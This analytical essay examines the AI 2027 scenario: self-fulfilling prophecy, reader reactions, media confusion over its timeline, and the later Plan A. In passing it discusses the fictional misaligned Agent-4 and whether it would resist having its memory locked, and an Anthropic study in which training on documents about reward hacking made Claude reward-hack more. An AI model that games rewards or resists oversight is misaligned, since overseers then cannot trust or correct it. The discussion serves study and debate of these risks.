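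AI 2027 gives readers a reason to race and a reason to make a deal. A reader who believes the chapters about Chinese espionage but finds misaligned AI far-fetched has a reason to race, while one who believes the chapters about Agent-4 has a reason to make a deal. The authors can't control which chapters a reader believes, and a disclaimer doesn't change the balance between the two messages. The critic who complained about the missing American rivals thought the race had overshadowed the warning, and that people should stop making prophecies about arms races because such prophecies tend to come true.

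That goes too far as a criticism of AI 2027. American officials were worried about Chinese technology long before April 2025, so AI 2027 hardly created a false belief that there was a race. At most it made the race more vivid. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made a similar charge about older writing by Scott Alexander, who contributed to AI 2027. In a post that a forum user shared in *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment*, Ngo suggested that Alexander's blog had significantly influenced several leading AI companies. Alexander's best-known essay there, *Meditations on Moloch*, is about destructive competition, and Ngo suggested it may have helped produce a race between those companies. The post's evidence is one admirer's remark about the essay, which doesn't show that the essay caused a race.

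### Being right and hoping to be wrong

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, worried less about racing than about resignation. Soon after the release, Huang wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", because the authors' credentials and confident narrative made the future look inevitable. Huang asked why the authors, if they hoped the story would not come true, had not shown readers where they could intervene. Huang developed the point with Jessica in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an episode of the Reboot podcast. A friend who worked on AI safety had found the scenario depressing, and Huang thought it odd that the fate of the universe should depend on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6.

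Kokotajlo replied online, and Huang summarised his answer on the podcast. Kokotajlo said the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but did not expect to have that much influence. The team's positive vision and policy advice would come later, he said, and would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately.

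Huang found this reasonable but thought he underrated his own influence, and asked why the team had not waited and published the forecast and advice together. One answer is that the wait would have been long. Weeks after the release, the AI Futures Project was still saying only that it "may" start work on policy recommendations, and Plan A took another year. Delaying a forecast about 2027 until July 2026 would have made it far less useful as a warning. But it would not have taken fifteen months to write a page of provisional advice, or notes of the kind Jessica suggested on who could have acted differently at each turning point.

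Kokotajlo's reply is also in tension with the team's hope of starting a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures". If the story has too little influence to be self-fulfilling, it probably has too little to steer anything. With enough influence to steer, it can also make its own predictions false, an outcome the team hoped for even though it aimed to be accurate.

The AI Futures Project agreed a bet with Diego Basch, who wins $100 if AI has not reached the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The team would therefore lose the bet if AI development paused for long enough, which is the outcome it most wants. The sum is trivial, but the team's reputation would suffer in the same way if a pause made its forecast wrong.

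The words "by default" suggest a way out. A doctor's warning about a heart attack is really a claim about what will happen if the patient goes on smoking, and the doctor has not made a mistake if the patient quits. Read like this, AI 2027 is a forecast of what happens if people mostly ignore it. The trouble is that nobody can observe the default once people have reacted:

| | A race was coming anyway | No race was coming |
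|---|---|---|
| **A race happens** | The forecast was accurate | The forecast was self-fulfilling |
| **No race happens** | The forecast was self-defeating | The forecast was wrong |

Anyone judging a forecast afterward can see what happened but has to guess what would have happened without the forecast. Merton described half of this problem when he wrote that a prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning. The other half is that a forecaster whose warning prevented a disaster looks the same as one who raised a false alarm. Only evidence about why people acted can help tell these cases apart, such as whether officials who signed a treaty had read the warning and believed it.

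### Stories in the training data

Another worry is that AI 2027 could influence how AIs behave, even if no human reader believes it. AI systems learn to write by predicting enormous amounts of text, some of it about AIs that betray people. An AI trained on AI 2027 might learn that a superintelligence behaves this way, and imitate it.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gave the team's answer in 2025. Companies first train a model to predict text, then train it further by rewarding particular answers and successful work. The team thinks this later training matters much more. Anthropic's Claude was trained on plenty of science fiction and still behaved mostly like the helpful assistant the company had rewarded it for being. In AI 2027, Agent-4 gets its bad goals from being rewarded for success at hard tasks, not from stories.

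The team also discussed the clearest evidence against its view. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of Claude on fake documents. Some documents described Claude as constantly "reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task properly, and others said it never did. The version that had read about reward hacking did it more often. But the researchers had added these documents in a separate round of training, which made them unusually prominent, and most kinds of further training on behaviour sharply reduced the effect. A slight increase remained in one condition, which the team acknowledged Hu and colleagues had not explained.

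Its practical arguments were that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies can filter such stories out of the training data if they turn out to matter. For a whole genre, the filtering argument seems better to me, since every author could make the first argument about their own story.

A commenter also objected that an AI facing a situation unlike anything in its later training may fall back on characters it has read about. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this possibility more seriously than the team does. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a forum post, collects passages in which he describes stories about rebellious AIs as a possible cause of real rebellion. ("Hyperstition" means a fiction that makes itself true.) If he is right, labelling a story as a forecast gives no protection, because an AI could still learn to imitate its characters.

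### Several futures instead of one

Other organisations have designed their scenarios differently. The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for the future of AI and left UK policy intervention out of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also published several scenarios instead of one.

Presenting five futures answers Huang's complaint about inevitability, since no reader can think all five will happen. Leaving out the home government's policy also deals with the two-button problem, because officials have to supply the options themselves and can ask how a given policy would do in each future.

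But this has drawbacks. Government decisions are a large part of what AI 2027 tries to predict, and a story that leaves them out can give readers the impression that events run their course whatever ministers decide. Writers who present five futures still have to choose which five. And if they attach no probabilities, the set is almost impossible to score, because whatever happens will probably resemble one of them. The AI 2027 team could find out that its forecast had been too fast only because it had committed to one path.

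AI 2027's branch is a weaker remedy than it looks, because both endings start from the same point, with a misaligned Agent-4, one dominant company and China two months behind. The branch varies a decision but keeps the assumptions fixed, so neither ending can show the worlds Buterin and Sergey had in mind. Separate scenarios can vary the assumptions too.

The authors relied on other people to describe those worlds. They wrote that they were "not particularly attached" to their scenario and invited readers to branch off wherever it first seemed wrong. When the AI Futures Project offered a $2,500 prize for rival scenarios, it named three earlier works that would have met the standard, including *AI and Leviathan* and *A History of The Future*. It also linked to an alternate branch by David Abecassis, who had given early feedback. This treats rivals generously and fits the claim that the team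 wanted accuracy more than agreement. It helps ordinary readers less, because the main site shows them two endings and they have to search for the other scenarios.

The team had already run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players in each game, and no two games went the same way. In some, governments left power to the leading company, and in others China invaded Taiwan. A table of how those games ended would have shown readers many more than two outcomes, though it would not have given real probabilities, since the players were not the real decision-makers.

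## How did readers take the distinction?

JD Vance, the US Vice President, is the most senior politician known to have read AI 2027. In 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered, if America paused and China did not, would "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?"

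The evidence on how people took AI 2027 comes from individual reactions like this one, not a survey, so it can show that someone read the scenario a certain way but not how many others did.

### The Vice President and the pause

The critic who had called AI 2027 an investor pitch took Vance's answer as proof that the scenario had failed. The critic wrote that, whatever the authors intended, people "broadly received" it as a recommendation, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. The critic suspected that the rewriting had made it too much of a techno-thriller to convey the safety message.

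Another forum reader found this uncharitable. American policymakers had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, the reader argued, so a vice president who did not immediately dismiss a pause had shown some real understanding of the danger. The critic still disagreed, saying that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, "the pause loses 100 times out of 100", and that anyone who wanted to make them resist regulation would offer them exactly that choice.

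The interview can't settle this. Nobody knows what Vance thought about a pause before he read the scenario. He had already brought up the arms race with China, and Douthat mentioned it again in the question. Douthat also asked whether the government *could* pause, not whether it should, so he was asking for a forecast. Vance expressed a worry but proposed no policy, so his answer is poor evidence that he took AI 2027 as advice to race or to slow down.

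Vance's worry also fits the story badly. In AI 2027, China asks for an arms control deal and Washington isn't interested. In the slowdown ending, America slows down even though China doesn't pause, and still comes out ahead, partly because China's AI is misaligned, a point another commenter made in the scenario's defence. Vance may have found those chapters implausible, or he may have already been afraid of China when he read them. If so, a clearer disclaimer would not have changed his answer.

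As for "broadly", the critic's evidence was this one interview.

### Readers who argued with the forecast

Most people who responded to AI 2027 at length treated it as a forecast. A few weeks after the release, the AI Futures Project published a round-up of reactions, and nearly all the objections in it concern what will happen. Philip, host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought China had a better chance of catching up than the scenario gave it, and that AI would do very well on coding tests long before it was a good coder. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could add 15–17% or more to the cost of an advanced data centre. Steve Newman objected that the predicted takeoff requires AI research to go about 250 times faster, which a single bottleneck could prevent.

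Wei Dai's question is the most revealing because it concerns the slowdown ending. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which would surely know it had been caught, lets the committee lock its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said it might count against the ending's plausibility. Someone who took the ending as a proposal would more likely have asked whether it was a good idea.

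Some of this criticism changed the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal had found real problems in the team's timelines model, which the team then adjusted. Johnson objected that the model assumed such strongly accelerating progress that it would predict AGI within a few years even starting from "a sloth with an abacus".

But the project chose what to include in the round-up, and readers who quietly draw a policy from a story don't usually publish essays on technical questions such as bottlenecks. The round-up also lists eight disagreements from Max Harms's review without mentioning that Harms called for slowing AI down.

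Harms kept forecast and recommendation apart more carefully than most. MIRI published the review as Harms's own view, not the institute's. It opens with Harms's annoyance that other coverage had buried the main prediction, a strong chance that everyone will effectively be dead within six years. Harms found only the race ending realistic and calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope", which Harms accepts as long as AI 2027 labels it as one.

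Harms then argues separately for a policy. Superintelligence looks less dangerous if it arrives after 2030, and researchers can already do useful alignment work on existing models, so there is no longer a good reason to rush ahead to see what the dangers are. If only one side stops, the other will overtake it, and if both stop, people will take the models to other countries. Harms concludes that only a global moratorium seems likely to work, though it would be extremely hard to achieve. This argument doesn't rely on the slowdown ending, in which a pause of a few months is enough.

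The reader who asked the team in 2025 for a second hopeful ending, made of actions the team would recommend, must also have understood that the published one was not a recommendation. In a remark that a forum commenter later quoted, Kokotajlo said bluntly that AI 2027 depicts "an incompetent government" in the grip of corporate lobbyists, and that the team was working on a branch that would show a competent one.

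### Readers who saw a policy in it

The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group Larsen had founded, used the forecast to argue for policy on the day it came out. The group's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls the scenario its authors' "best guess" and says everyone should absorb it "to understand the need for immediate action". The group chiefly wanted the government to carry out national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. It also proposed collecting data on cyber incidents from AI companies and speeding up research into how AI systems reach their answers.

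This is a legitimate use of a forecast. The group did not attribute its proposals to the scenario and could not have derived them from it, because it had already submitted them to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan. It also wrote that the US must address the risks "whether superintelligent AI systems emerge in one year or ten", so its advice did not depend on the date. The group's summary ends at the crisis, when governments and companies must decide whether to pause, continue or even attack a rival, and does not present either ending as the answer.

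Still, the post does not mention Larsen's connection with the group. A reader who knew about it could reasonably suspect that the forecast and the lobbying belonged together, even though the authors had kept advice out of the scenario. They were less strict about this in interviews. The AI Futures Project wrote in its round-up that the outlines of any future policy advice "shouldn't be too surprising to anyone who's listened to our podcasts". By then, about 166,000 people had watched one of those interviews, where they could have heard the forecast and the authors' opinions together.

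Some Chinese readers were more suspicious. A group of researchers collected nine Chinese-language pieces about AI 2027, mostly from its first few days. The busiest was a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, with more than 36 answers and about 155,000 views. Several people there called the scenario "semi-science fiction" and suggested its predictions might be meant to influence American policy. Many complained that it was biased against China. Others took it seriously as a forecast, one of them because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well.

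Some other readers in China saw only summaries that left out what they needed to draw a lesson about the race. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline of the scenario with every reference to China removed. One blogger's account stopped at October 2027 in the race branch and left out the slowdown ending. Such summaries did not include the choice of endings, so people who knew AI 2027 only through them would not have seen the disclaimer in the box above the two endings.

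### The year in the title

A larger group of readers accepted that AI 2027 was a prediction but mistakenly thought it predicted that AGI would arrive in 2027. That was the modal, or single most likely, year, and the authors' median years were later.

The difference matters because forecasts of AGI have a long tail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The modal year is 2027, but the forecaster sees an 82% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is the end of 2029, when the chances add up to 50%.

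On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note to the introduction of AI 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the authors explained that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, and that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely. But when the team published a new forecasting model a few weeks later, newspapers reported that the end of the world had been postponed.

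The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* carried a Guardian story, according to which Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The verb "delays" in the headline makes him sound as if he sets the date rather than forecasts it. On 7 January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described him as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end.

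The AI Futures Project replied that month with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which names articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror and sorts their mistakes into three kinds. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, some compared the old modal year with a new median, and some attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo because the new model's website displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default.

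Together, these mistakes can make a modest revision look dramatic. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if 2028 means mid-2028. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years. But anyone who compares the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median, and thinks both came from Kokotajlo, will wrongly conclude that his forecast slipped by more than seven years. The modal year had hardly moved; Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them.

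The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. In its clarification, it called the comparison of mode and median wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or new modes very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's numbers first. It also wrote that people other than journalists had struggled to follow how its views had changed.

Harms had predicted in the MIRI review that people would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast, because it left out unlikely events. Harms wished AI 2027 had warned of this backlash more visibly than in places such as a footnote.

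The disclaimers say that AI 2027 is not a recommendation, but they may have made readers more likely to treat 2027 as a firm date. In everyday speech, a prediction is a claim that something will happen, and it is wrong if the thing doesn't happen. Forecasters use the word for a range of possibilities with a probability attached to each. Someone who reads that the scenario's goal is predictive accuracy has good reason to judge it by whether its events happen in the year in its title. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the scenario's own title did not include that caveat.

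Lifland said on AXRP that the name had helped draw more attention to the date than the team had expected. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast. He didn't think the attention was all bad, since many people came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the team's message. One forum commenter thought it was very predictable that the public would focus on the timeline.

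Many readers didn't need the correction. One reminded others in the LessWrong post *ai 2027 thoughts* that 2027 was "just a guess" about when the key decisions would come. This reader found 2030 more plausible and thought the authors had been suitably uncertain in their forecasts.

Mistaking AI 2027 for a firm prediction of disaster in 2027 also affects how people judge the advice, because it can make a later date look like a reason to relax. The AI Futures Project listed among its unchanged beliefs that AGI might come soon, "and thus we should be prepared". That recommendation needs only a substantial chance of early arrival. Lifland said that after the supposed postponement, Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

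### Did a plainer label help?

Journalists mostly described Plan A correctly as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) said the group behind a report "predicting dire outcomes" had a "new prescription". A Semafor columnist contrasted last year's "gloomy prediction" with the group now "advocating" US-China cooperation. In a LessWrong post, *plan a by ai 2040*, a reader who largely endorsed the advice read it more as hopes for good policies than as predictions of actual ones, and placed the story "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". None of these writers thought the AI Futures Project expected the treaty to happen.

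But the Semafor columnist also thought AI 2027 clearly showed that the AI safety movement had used fear as a motivator, and that optimism might be a better "sales pitch". So the columnist called AI 2027 a prediction but still treated it as an attempt to persuade. Kokotajlo told Semafor that even Plan A was meant as careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

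On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked who scenarios like AI 2027 were for, saying that politicians have no interest in some of the stranger ideas in them. Another guessed that politicians' staff read the scenarios, and that publishing them raises the authors' standing enough for someone to ask their advice in person.

Other readers understood that Plan A was a recommendation but still judged it by its plausibility. The Semafor columnist compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, acknowledges that the authors call Plan A a recommendation and that their individual estimates of its chance of happening are only 3–15%. Friedman objects that the story assumes the political change the policy needs, so it can't test the policy.

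Friedman also cites the authors' estimate that the agreement would have roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This is a stronger objection to the advice than the low odds of adoption, because it concerns whether the agreement would work if adopted. The authors can answer that the alternatives are worse, but they have to defend that answer with forecasts.

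That may be why the label still needed repeating. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, listed first among his arguments the statement that Plan A is not a prediction. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it "isn't another prediction" and called it a wish list. Yet Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, introduced it as a positive vision "that involves more freaky predictions". The AI Futures Project's own description for search engines and link previews calls it a "detailed forecast and recommendation". Both descriptions are accurate, because Plan A assumes the main American decisions and predicts most of the rest.

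In this small sample, readers understood the purpose of Plan A better than that of AI 2027, but the label may be only part of the reason. A story in which two rival governments agree to slow down looks like a proposal even without a label. Axios and Semafor had also both interviewed Kokotajlo before they published, and they could explain Plan A by contrasting it with AI 2027. In April 2025, there was no companion document to compare the forecast with.

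The AI Futures Project also explained AI 2027 much more briefly on the front page of Plan A, writing that the scenario had predicted the race between AI companies would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The second outcome is the slowdown ending, this time described as something to avoid.
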